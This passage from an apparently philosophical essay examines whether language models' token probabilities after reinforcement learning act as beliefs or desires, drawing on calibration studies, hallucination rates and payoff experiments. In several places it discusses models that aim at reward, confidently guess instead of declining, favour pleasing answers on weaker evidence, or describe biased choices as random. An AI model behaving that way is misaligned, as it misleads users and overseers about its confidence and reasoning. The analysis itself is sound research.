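| Best response | 1 | Another call that would be right more often |
| Events | 0.6 | A count of how the coin lands |

The targets are easy to confuse because all three produce probabilities for the same words. After "The keys to the cabinet", a base model should give "are" a probability roughly equal to how often writers use it there. If someone instead asks the model which word is most likely to come next, a good answer is always "are", so the probability of that answer should be close to 1. *Express Your Doubts* criticises earlier researchers for expecting the two probabilities to be the same.

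How often text mentions something can also differ from how often it occurs. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. A high probability for "green" may therefore be an accurate forecast of text, even though it would be wrong as an estimate of how many bananas are green.

Pretraining adjusts a model's probabilities to match text, while reinforcement learning mostly adjusts them to produce the best response, but both can lead to the same number. If people in documents sensibly pick heads when asked to predict the toss of a coin that favours heads, an accurate forecast of the text will give "heads" a probability near 1. So a probability near 1 is not in itself a sign of reinforcement learning. Training on example answers falls between the two. It adjusts the model's probabilities to match fixed text, as pretraining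 does, but developers chose that text because it answers questions well.

*Express Your Doubts* also works out when a token probability would equal the probability of an event. It uses its model of an agent whose desires are ways of turning beliefs into words. If the text makes clear that the agent saw the coin land and always reports what he sees, "heads" should be as likely as the coin makes it. If he hasn't seen the coin, the probability of the word is

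P("heads") = Σ P(f) × P(f produces "heads" from his beliefs)

where each f is a way of answering and the sum covers all of them. The word and the event are then sure to have the same probability only if his estimate of the coin is correct and he also calls heads exactly as often as he thinks it will land. The second condition is a strange way to answer, since always calling the likelier side would be right more often.

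Suppose the agent correctly believes that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. He has a three-quarters chance of naming the likelier side and a one-quarter chance of calling heads with a probability that matches his belief. His overall probability of saying "heads" is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6, or 0.9. An agent who wrongly believed that the coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, and always matched his calls to that belief, would also say "heads" with probability 0.9. We can't tell from this probability alone whether it differs from the coin's actual rate of 0.6 because of a false belief or because of how the agent chooses his answer.

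For a base model, though, this agent is whoever seems to be writing the document. A model that predicts a gambler's next call may need to represent what the gambler believes and wants, but it need not share those beliefs and desires, just as a biographer need not share the subject's. A tuned model may have no separate writer to predict, so the question of whose desire it is becomes pressing only after tuning.

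The paper recommends asking a model to state its probability in words or figures. An agent who aims at accuracy will say "60 percent" only if that is his real estimate, but if he has to answer in one word, the same aim leads him to give the likelier answer almost every time. The paper also cites the well-known overconfidence of tuned models' token probabilities as support for its view, since the probability a model gives to the best response should be higher than the chance that the response is true. That explanation is sensible, but a model with inflated beliefs would look overconfident too.

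### Goodness, value and habit

Even if a tuned probability isn't a forecast of text, it is a poor measure of how good a continuation is, because probabilities, unlike goodness, have to add up to 1. Asked to name a cat, a model might give each of twenty equally good names a probability of 0.05. Asked to call a coin toss, it might give "heads" 0.99 because "heads" received slightly more reward than "tails" over a long training run. It would be odd to conclude that "heads" is about twenty times as good as any of the names.

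Reinforcement learning does have a measure of how good an action is, called an action value, which is the total reward a system can expect if it takes the action and then continues in its usual way. Imagine a program in a maze with one junction, where turning left leads to cheese eight times in ten, turning right three times in ten, and cheese earns a reward of 1. One kind of program stores a value for each turn, moves that value a little towards the reward each time it takes the turn, and usually takes the turn with the higher value. Its value for "left" settles near 0.8. Another kind adjusts its probabilities directly, by the rule for "heads" and "tails" above, and ends up turning left with a probability close to 1.

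The 0.8 looks like a prediction because it is an average that the program corrects against results. It also makes the program turn left, much as a rat goes where it has found cheese. If an engineer changed the 0.8 to 0.1, the program would turn right, but that seems more like breaking a habit than removing a desire for cheese, because the rewards would bring the number back up as long as the program occasionally tried the left turn. I'd call the 0.8 a prediction that affects action only because the program has a rule to prefer higher values. The engineer could reverse that rule without changing either prediction, as one would expect of a compound state.

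Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, ask whether learners of the second kind have values too, with animals in mind. Evidence that brains represent values is weaker than researchers once thought, and some have proposed that animals directly adjust their tendencies to act, through a method called policy gradient. Fox and Loewenstein reply that such a learner needs values to learn, though not to act, because the update for each action depends on how much reward followed it.

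A single coin call doesn't show this, because the reward comes at once and no later reward follows. In a long reply, an early word such as "Proof" matters because of what it leads to, so the update must use the reward that arrives later. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the learner adds up that later reward, uses the total for one update and discards it. Fox and Loewenstein call such estimates "volatile", because the learner doesn't keep them or consult them when it acts.

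In reinforcement learning, language models usually learn by policy-gradient methods. In one common version, the training software collects several replies to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The software computes the average, so the network that produces the replies need not store it. Other versions train a second network to estimate expected reward, but a chatbot doesn't need that network to generate text. A tuned model can therefore output "heads" without containing any estimate of the reward for "heads". This fits better with a pushmi-pullyu representation or a bare disposition to act than with a compound state.

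That doesn't show that tuned models lack such estimates, since a network might develop them if they helped it choose good replies. Fox and Loewenstein also insist that the learner is the whole algorithm, not just the network that acts. On their view, the system that learned to say "heads" did represent value, and people who use the finished chatbot interact with only one part of that system.

### Selected for reward, or aiming at it

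Developers optimise a base model for prediction and a tuned model for reward, but it doesn't follow that the base model is trying to predict or that the tuned model is trying to get reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* develops this objection for policy-gradient methods. It defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. An example is someone who would choose the pleasure of eating a pizza over actually eating it.

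The essay describes an imaginary robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to put the rubbish away, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The presses don't strengthen thoughts about the button if those thoughts played no part in putting the rubbish away. The robot may later learn what the button does and still have no inclination to press it.

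Training selects the robots that get the most reward, but they need not aim at reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but most animals don't have that aim.

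The argument from function can therefore show only that training strengthened "heads" because "heads" scored well. A model with that history might be disposed to say "heads", to sound confident, to please raters or to get reward, since any of these dispositions would have produced the same calls during training. The essay argues against assuming that the model is disposed to get reward, though it allows that agents may come to care about reward to some degree. It also leaves open how starting from a pretrained language model affects this. Such a model's pretraining text already discusses rewards and raters, so training may be able to strengthen thoughts about them from the beginning.

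A base model learns from so much text that we can reasonably expect it to predict text well. We should be less sure that a tuned model has learned what its raters had in mind, because preference data are much scarcer and raters have biases.

A copied model is a harder case for the argument from function. Suppose developers train a second model to predict a tuned model's replies, until both give the same probabilities for every prompt. Both give "heads" a probability of 0.99, the original because "heads" earned reward and the copy because the original says "heads" that often. According to the argument from function, the original's number is a directive and the copy's is a forecast, even though no one could tell the models apart by prompting them. Smith would presumably assign both numbers the same direction of fit, because the models have the same tendencies.

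Developers often train small models on the answers of larger ones, so the case is realistic apart from the perfect match. It suggests that the question of function is narrower than the question of belief and desire. Function explains why a token probability has its value and what would count as its failing. To predict what a model will do next, we need to know its present tendencies, and its training history is only evidence about those.

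### Rewarding truth

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that reinforcement learning can move a model toward belief, though so far it has seemed to do the opposite. They grant that a language model represents the world and ask whether any of its representations are beliefs. They apply the familiar test of whether a representation is defective if it is false, as a belief is but something merely imagined is not.

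The internal states of a base model serve to predict text, including any detailed picture of the world it builds up. A false but simple picture that predicted the documents better than the truth would therefore not be defective. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that base models generally have no beliefs about the world. Their token probabilities could still have the direction of fit of a belief towards text, since a forecast of what people write about Paris can be accurate without being an opinion about Paris.

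Reinforcement learning can change the standard. If raters reward truthful answers, training will favour internal states that help the model to be truthful, and truth then becomes part of those states' function. Hofweber and colleagues think the states may then be beliefs. They allow that the same could happen if developers connected the model to a camera, or trained it on text deliberately selected for being true. Text that merely happened to be true wouldn't be enough, because a state's function depends on why it is there.

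Hofweber and colleagues raise a doubt about their own argument because human raters reward what they think is true, even when it is false. If most raters believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a model is rewarded for agreeing. This is less of a problem where a program checks the answer, as in arithmetic, but very few questions about the world can be checked that way.

Their conclusion is compatible with the earlier one, that reward gives a token probability the function of getting a word written, because the two concern different states. If a model earns reward for predicting coin flips correctly, an internal representation of how the coin tends to land is useful because it is accurate, and the probability of "heads" is useful because it produces a correct prediction. The same reward can therefore favour both a belief-like state and a desire-like state.

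The difference between these states causes trouble for another of their proposals. Hofweber and colleagues measure a model's credence in a proposition by asking whether it is the case and comparing the probabilities of assent and dissent:

credence = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "yes" and similar answers, 0.2 to "no" and similar answers, and the remaining 0.2 to evasive replies, the formula gives it a credence of 0.75. The formula suits a model whose probability of saying "yes" rises gradually with its confidence. But a model that earns reward for correct answers does best to say "yes" whenever a proposition is more likely than not. Its measured credence would then be close to 1 even for a proposition that was barely more likely than not. So the formula is least reliable for the models that Hofweber and colleagues think are most likely to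 have beliefs. They warn that it would fail for a model that has learned to lie, but it also fails for an honest model trained in this way.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also reward a model for saying how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write an answer followed by a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

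c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used to judge probabilities. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best to state its real chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be correct. For a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, "heads" with a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average. "Heads" with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.27, and "tails" with a confidence of 0.4 earns 0.16.

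Damani and colleagues point out that a logarithmic score, although it also rewards honest probabilities, can encourage wrong answers. If we replace the squared term with the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, calling heads with a confidence of 0.6 earns about −0.07 on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, such as "banana", earns 0 if the model gives it zero confidence. The model can therefore make its forecast perfect by choosing an answer that is sure to fail, much as the program that forecasts bank failures can make its own forecasts come true.

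The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open base model, and trained it on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. These included both of the relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, only one for another third and neither for the rest, so the model often lacked information it needed. For comparison, the researchers trained the same base model with a reward for correct answers only. Neither run had a penalty for moving away from the base model.

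Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence. A model that was right 70 percent of the time when it claimed 90 percent confidence would have an error of 0.2. The last column shows the average for six other sets of questions, which the models had not trained on.

| Model and source of confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other questions |
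|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for correctness, token probability of the answer | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Rewarded for correctness and calibration, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The additional reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on the original task and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions, the error was 0.21, less than half that of the model rewarded only for correctness but still large, so the model had not learned to estimate its chance of being correct on every kind of question.

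The model rewarded only for correctness was right 63 percent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have if it claimed complete certainty about every answer. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The token probabilities of the same answers, however, ranked a right answer above a wrong one 72 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the stated confidence of the model trained for calibration. So reinforcement learning had not erased the information about which answers were likely to be right, even though the token probabilities were far too high to serve as credences.

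Damani and colleagues think those probabilities are high because the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning. If it has already written that the answer is Lisbon, it will almost certainly repeat "Lisbon" when it answers, no matter how doubtful the reasoning was. A probability near 1 is then a good forecast of the next word but a poor estimate of whether the answer is true.

The calibration reward gives the stated confidence the direction of fit of a belief. The model states its confidence after giving its answer, so the number can't affect whether the answer is correct. If the number doesn't match the facts, only a different number would have earned more reward. So reinforcement learning doesn't always push a model's outputs towards desire. The direction depends on whether the reward is tied to a fact that the output can't change. If raters preferred replies that sounded confident,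 the same kind of training would favour "0.95" as a way to please them, whether or not the answer was likely to be right.

Even under the calibration reward, it is the number the model writes that has belief's direction of fit, not the probability of writing it. A model with a 60 percent chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by writing "0.6" every time. The token probability of "0.6" would then be close to 1, but that probability would not measure the model's confidence in its answer.

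## Observational evidence: token probabilities before and after reinforcement learning

Few developers reward a model for accurate confidence, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticizes most of them for not measuring it. Researchers who have measured it usually give a base model and a tuned model the same questions and compare their probabilities. These comparisons show how tuning changes the probabilities, but it is harder to tell whether they show a change in direction of fit, because quite different states could produce the same probabilities.

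### Calibration before and after tuning

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU dataset and compared the probability it gave each answer, A to D, with how often answers with that probability were right. Before post-training the two generally matched, so an answer with a probability of 0.8 was right about 80 percent of the time. Afterwards they matched much less closely. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because OpenAI combined it with training on example answers.

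A letter is a single token, so its probability is easy to read, but most answers can be worded in many ways, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts each question to a model 50 times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and takes the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers name Paris, the confidence is 0.7. The researchers ran more than 650 of these evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions.

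Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and the small ones did as well as the large ones. Many of the tuned models were overconfident. The table gives the calibration errors of one pair of models on a set of mostly competition-level mathematics problems.

| Model | One-word answer | Full sentence | Written reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
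| Qwen3-8B, tuned | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |

The error of 0.947 looks suspicious, since a model could only reach it by being almost certain of its answers and almost always wrong. Qwen models sometimes wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt asked for one word, and the researchers discarded answers that were too long, so the format may explain part of the error. The error of 0.507 for full sentences is probably more reliable.

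When the models wrote out their reasoning, the tuned model had the smaller calibration error. The base model was underconfident here, because its most common answer was right more often than that answer's share of the 50 attempts would suggest. The base model had not been through reinforcement learning, so poor calibration is not a reliable sign of it.

Nakkiran and colleagues also found that a Mistral base model and a version trained only on example answers were better calibrated than a version trained on example answers and then with direct preference optimisation. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of training on preferences than the GPT-4 plots do.

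### Why base models are calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues suggest why training a model to predict text could make its confidence match how often its answers are right. Suppose a model is 70 percent confident on a group of questions but right on only 60 percent of them. It would predict its training documents better if it gave its most likely answers to those questions a lower probability, and pretraining should make such an easy improvement. This requires the model to predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. It usually can't do that for a long calculation, which would explain why base models are poorly calibrated after written reasoning.

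Pretraining corrects a model as the detective corrects his list, except that the model is made to match text. Documents that contain quiz questions mostly give the right answers, so a model that matches the documents will also roughly match the facts. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A base model can be calibrated about quiz answers without having any belief about whether they are true.

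The adjustment in their proof has the same mathematical form as the reward tilt. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated, in their sense, exactly when no adjustment of this form that depends only on its confidence would improve its predictions. Reinforcement learning may apply such an adjustment to increase reward, even if it doesn't improve the predictions.

In the coin example, a reward for correct calls and a reward for the word "heads" both raised a probability of 0.6 to 0.917. The same increase could happen on yes-or-no questions where a base model gives the likelier answer a probability of 0.6 and that answer is right 60 percent of the time. After training with either kind of reward, the answer would still be right only 60 percent of the time, so the calibration error would be 0.317. Since the error would be the same in both cases, we could not use it to identify which reward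 caused it.

### Reinforcement learning for correct answers

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. The model's average confidence on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A measure of overconfidence, which counts only groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training, so the study shows the effect of adding more reinforcement learning to a tuned model.

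Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence follows from the objective, because a model can earn the most reward by putting all its probability on one correct reply. But spreading the probability over many correct replies would earn just as much, so the objective doesn't require putting it all on one.

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) used 500 commonsense questions to train two copies of Qwen3-8B, one directly on the correct answers and the other by reinforcement learning. Training on the correct answers reduced calibration error from 0.168 to 0.060, while reinforcement learning reduced it only to 0.148. Most of that smaller improvement came from the second copy's accuracy, which rose from 80.5 to 83.8 percent while its confidence stayed close to 1.

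Written reasoning could account for much of the difference in calibration between the copies, so the difference may not show that reward prevents good calibration. Only the copy trained by reinforcement learning wrote out its reasoning before answering. Yaldiz and colleagues found, as Damani and colleagues had suspected, that the final token mostly repeats a decision the model has already reached in its reasoning.

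The same model can also look underconfident in one study and overconfident in another because the studies measure confidence differently. Suppose a model reasons its way to "Lisbon" in 30 of 50 attempts and to "Porto" in the other 20, and always gives the answer it has just reached. Its confidence is 0.6 by the method of Nakkiran and colleagues and about 1 by the method of Yaldiz and colleagues.

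### Predicting other people's text

A more direct test of whether a tuned model still forecasts text is to measure how well it predicts each token of a given text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports this test for base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and OLMo. The tuned models predicted worse than the base models on web pages, scientific papers and news, and also on conversations with chat assistants. They still did worse after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on each collection of text.

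The result for conversations is a problem for Congdon's view that a tuned model predicts what a helpful assistant would say. If that were its main skill, it should predict such an assistant better than a base model does. Congdon could answer that it predicts one particular assistant, whose style differs from those in the test. The tuned models did predict their own replies very well. On their own text, their most likely token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models on theirs. But tuning could raise this probability just by making the models write more predictable text.

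Li and colleagues suggest that tuned models need this predictability to plan, because writing a long, coherent answer requires a model to predict what it will write later. They generated 100 replies to each of 80 prompts and adjusted the sampling so that base and tuned models had similar overall variety in their wording. The same passages, which the researchers call "anchor spans", still recurred across the tuned models' replies. On average, the most common ten-word run for a prompt appeared in 60 percent of a tuned model's replies. The recurring passages also tended to appear in the same order, like the headings of an outline.

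An outline suggests an intention, which has the world-to-mind direction of fit, but stock phrases can recur without a plan. A best man may begin every wedding speech with the same joke and end it with the same toast because audiences liked them before. If anchor spans are parts of a plan, a model that someone diverts should find another way to reach the next one, but the recurrence alone doesn't show that it would.

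In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, token probabilities still helped to tell right answers from wrong ones after tuning, so tuning leaves some of the information a forecaster would need. But the wording of a question may matter more after tuning. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares Llama 2's base and chat versions on paraphrases of the same questions. The base model was well calibrated on individual paraphrases. Differences between paraphrases accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's. This could mean that the chat model has learned separate responses to separate wordings, whereas a belief about a fact shouldn't depend on how someone asks about it. The share could also be larger simply because the chat model gave more uniform answers to each wording. With invented figures, if the variation between wordings stays at 1 and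 the variation within each wording falls from 4 to 1, the share due to wording rises from a fifth to a half, although the wording matters no more than before.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when a user supplies the same answer. People also often trust a conclusion more if they worked it out themselves, and sometimes they are right to. The difference counts against belief only if the model's own answers are no more reliable than the user's, because a pure credence should then not change with the speaker.

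### Random numbers and games

Forecasts are easier to tell apart from preferences when a question has no correct answer. For example, a fair random choice of a whole number from 0 to 10 gives each number one chance in eleven. A forecast of what people would say gives 7 some extra weight, while a model that prefers 7 might say it nearly every time. West and Potts found a strong bias toward 7 in tuned models, which looks more like a preference than a forecast.

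They also asked the models for sequences of ten numbers. Truly random sequences of this kind most often contain three repeats, and only about one in 650 has none. The base models most often produced three repeats, but every tuned model most often produced none. Avoiding repeats made some of the larger tuned models use the eleven numbers more evenly than the base model did, so they would have scored as more random on a test of evenness alone.

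People also avoid repeats when they try to be random, so the tuned models' sequences look human. But an output that looks human may not be a forecast of what humans do. The base models, which were trained only to forecast text, didn't avoid repeats, perhaps because many of the random sequences in their training documents came from computers.

Favouring particular moves can make a model easier to beat in games. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that had access to their probabilities and always countered the most likely move. The larger base model lost 15 percentage points more often than it won. For the tuned models of the same size, the gap was 21 to 50 points. In a hiding game with seven places to hide, a player who chose at random would win 71 points more often than it lost. The larger base model won 51 points more often than it lost, while the tuned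 models ranged from 6 points ahead to 38 points behind.

A player who wanted to win and realised its opponent was anticipating its moves would vary them. The tuned models could see the earlier rounds of each game, including their losses, but nobody told them that the program could read their probabilities. So they may have wanted to win and misjudged the opponent. They were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as a player might be if it thought a successful approach would keep working. But a model that played "rock" out of habit would lose in much the same way, and it would need neither a desire to win nor a belief about the opponent.

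Some models describe a choice as random when it isn't. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) examined cases where five tuned models seemed to say that they were answering at random. Random choices would score about 50 percent on the paper's measure, and higher scores indicate a preference for one of the options. The models scored between 64 and 79 percent on a set of questions about social stereotypes. The researchers found these cases by searching for words such as "coin flip", "guess" and "not sure", so some of the models may only have been expressing doubt, which is compatible with leaning towards one option.

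### How often deployed models guess

Users of a chatbot usually can't see its token probabilities, but they can see whether it answers or admits that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests models, measures this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers a model gives as a share of all the questions it doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines to answer.

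The rates vary widely. The firm reported 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in late October 2026 and 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in November. Yet Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second only to Claude Fable 5.2 for factual accuracy. A highly accurate model can evidently still guess at most of the questions it can't answer correctly.

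This looks like a difference in policy. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −c, and declining scores 0. If a model's credence in its best answer is p, answering scores p − (1 − p)c on average, so the model should answer whenever p is greater than c/(1 + c). It should therefore always guess if c is 0, but answer only when p is above one half if c is 1. Most benchmarks score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes, so developers who train for high scores may be teaching their models to guess.

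Guessing rates of 59 and 4 percent could come from two models with identical credences. For example, each might fail to answer 100 questions correctly, with a credence in its best answer of 0.7 on four questions, 0.3 on 55 and 0.02 on 41. A model that answers whenever its credence is above 0.2 would guess 59 times, and one that answers only above 0.5 would guess four times. The models would have the same beliefs and differ only in how much weight they give to avoiding errors.

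But two models with the same policy could also produce these rates. If both answer only when their credence is above 0.5, one may wrongly have such a credence in 59 answers and the other in only four. The model that guesses more would then be worse at assigning low credence to wrong answers. The rates alone can't rule this out, especially since each model fails on a different set of questions.

Sudden changes between releases seem to support the policy explanation. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92 to 51 percent at maximum effort with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a fall of 38 percentage points from one Gemini release to the next. If a model knows roughly as much as before but guesses far less, only its willingness to guess may have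 changed. This would be some evidence for a compound state, since developers would have altered the preference without changing the beliefs.

However, accuracy measures how many answers a model knows, not how well it can tell which ones it knows. Damani and colleagues made a model's stated confidence much better calibrated while its accuracy stayed about the same. OpenAI and Google might have done something similar. New releases also differ from old ones in many other ways, so comparing them is a crude way to test separability.

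A low rate isn't proof of self-knowledge either. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1 percent, in a September 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. To tell a cautious model from one that has self-knowledge, we would need to know how often each would have been right on the questions it declined.

### Which observations would favour one reading

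Suppose a tuned model gives its answers a probability of 0.98 and is right 70 percent of the time. Its calibration error is 0.28, which has at least three possible explanations. The model might be far too sure that its answers are true, or it might prefer answers of that kind whether or not they are true. It might also have an accurate credence of 0.7 and simply name the likelier answer. *Express Your Doubts* argues that in this last case we shouldn't expect the model's token probability to match its accuracy.

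Good calibration is just as hard to interpret, because developers can produce it with a reward. Ma and colleagues rewarded the reasoning and the stated confidence in each reply separately. Across five sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's calibration error fell from 0.435 to 0.128, and its accuracy improved as much as it did with ordinary reinforcement learning. Yaldiz and colleagues applied a calibration reward to the probability of the answer token and reduced the error by up to 9 percentage points. A well-calibrated tuned model may therefore have learned to give accurate probabilities because training rewarded them, rather than kept its base model's forecasts. Only a change in the reward would show what the model does when accurate probabilities are no longer rewarded.

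Comparing answers that are equally well supported but not equally welcome is more informative. For example, a model might predict that a user's business plan will succeed or that it will fail. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.98 to answers of both kinds. If 70 percent of each kind are right, the probability is a distorted measure of how likely an answer is to be true, but a single conversion table could correct it. This would favour belief. If 50 percent of the encouraging answers and 90 percent of the discouraging ones are right, the model gives encouraging answers on weaker evidence.

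Even that pattern might come from wishful thinking, which is a fault in a belief. The model's stated probabilities could help test this. If it also writes that the plans have a 98 percent chance of success, its beliefs may be biased. If it privately estimates 50 percent but still tells users that the plans will succeed, its estimate is accurate but its answer doesn't follow it. A compound state would explain this mismatch well, provided that the model makes the same estimate in many contexts and uses it for other purposes, such as advising an investor. A habit of encouraging people would explain it too, unless the model also finds other ways to please them when its usual phrases don't work.

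If a model had a besire, a single state that is both a belief and a desire, we would expect its estimates, answers and further reasoning to shift together, however the question was worded and whoever was asking. But a separate belief and desire could also shift together if nothing ever changed one without the other, so we can't tell from this pattern alone whether the model has one state or two.

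## Experimental tests that change the evidence or the payoffs

Comparisons between models leave many explanations open, because models usually differ in several ways at once. An experimenter can instead ask one model the same question several times, changing only the evidence or only the payoffs for the possible answers.

### Four versions of one question

Most of the philosophical conditions for belief and desire involve a change in either the evidence or the payoffs. Smith's condition for belief concerns what happens when contrary evidence appears, while Tenenbaum's and Gregory's conditions for desire concern what is good or what there is reason to do. A researcher can test for both kinds of condition with four versions of a prompt: the original, one with new evidence, one with new payoffs, and one with new evidence and new payoffs.

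Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 60 percent chance that her patient has a bacterial infection. A negative test should lower her estimate, but news that the antibiotic has serious side effects should not. Either could change what she prescribes, but her desire for the patient to recover should stay the same.

| Candidate | New evidence, same payoffs | Same evidence, new payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | Changes | Stays the same |
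| Desire for an outcome | Mostly stays the same | Changes if the outcome is worth more or less |
| Action based on a compound state | Changes | Changes |
| Action based on a besire | Changes | Changes |
| Pushmi-pullyu representation | Changes if the evidence is of a kind the signal responds to | Stays the same until further training |
| Habit or other bare disposition | Changes only if the cue for it disappears | Stays the same until further training |

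Some desires depend on beliefs, which is why the word "mostly" appears in the table. The doctor wants to prescribe an antibiotic only because she thinks it will help, so a negative test can end that desire without affecting her desire for the patient to recover. A researcher therefore has to specify which desire an experiment tests.

Payoffs in a prompt are also a kind of evidence. If a prompt says that a wrong answer loses ten points, the model can learn how to get points, but it may not want them. Researchers would probably have to train the model further or alter the network to change what it wants, rather than what it believes about how to get it. The model might also take a severe penalty as a sign that the question is hard, which would be a good reason for a lower credence. Researchers can check for this by asking the model to state a probability in all four versions.

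### The coin with new evidence and new payoffs

The formula for tuned probabilities gives exact predictions for the coin example, in which a reward for correct calls and a reward for the word "heads" both raised a probability of 0.6 to 0.917. Suppose the prompt now contains evidence that lowers the chance of heads to 0.3, that the base model's probability falls to match, and that training covered prompts of this kind. With beta still at 0.1, the odds of "heads" for the model rewarded for correct calls are

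(0.3 / 0.7) × exp((0.3 − 0.7) / 0.1) = 0.0078

which is a probability of 0.008. If raters simply like the word "heads", the odds are (0.3 / 0.7) × exp(0.2 / 0.1), or 3.17, and the probability is still 0.76. The two models gave identical answers before, but they now give nearly opposite ones.

The probability falls to 0.76 only because the penalty preserves some of the base model's influence. If beta were 0.05, the probability would fall just from 0.988 to 0.959, which is closer to what we'd expect of a pure desire to say "heads".

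Suppose the evidence stays the same, but developers cut the reward for a correct call of "heads" from 1 to 0.5 and retrain the model. "Heads" now earns 0.3 on average and "tails" still earns 0.4, so the odds that the model says "heads" are 1.5 × exp(−1), or 0.55, and the probability falls from 0.917 to 0.36. The coin is as likely to land heads as before, so a credence about the coin would not have changed. For the model whose raters like the word, the comparable change is to cut their bonus for "heads" from 0.2 to 0.1.

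| Output | Original | Chance of heads falls to 0.3 | Payoff for "heads" halved | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "heads", rewarded for correct calls | 0.917 | 0.008 | 0.36 | 0.002 |
| Probability of "heads", raters like the word | 0.917 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Best stated probability that the coin landed heads | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Changing both the evidence and the payoffs shows how they combine. For the model rewarded for correct calls, halving the payoff lowers the log odds by 3 when the chance of heads is 0.6, but by only 1.5 when it is 0.3, because a prize for correctly calling heads matters less when heads is unlikely. For the model whose raters like the word, halving the bonus lowers the log odds by 1 whatever the chance of heads. So if the effect of a payoff depends on the probability of earning it, that is some evidence that the model combines the two,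 as someone with a belief and a desire would.

The penalty for the stated probability in the table is the squared difference between that number and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Changing the payoffs for calls or halving the whole penalty doesn't affect the best number to state. But halving the penalty only when the coin lands heads lowers the best number to 0.43, which is no longer the honest answer. A stated probability should therefore stay the same when payoffs change only if the honest answer still has the lowest expected penalty.

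The fall from 0.917 to 0.36 doesn't show that the model has a desire, because retraining would change a habit just as easily. An experiment can distinguish a habit from a desire only if it changes the payoffs without retraining the model.

### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) varied both the evidence and the payoffs without retraining the models. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first domain, the model read a patient's medical profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the rest, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and predicted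 which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

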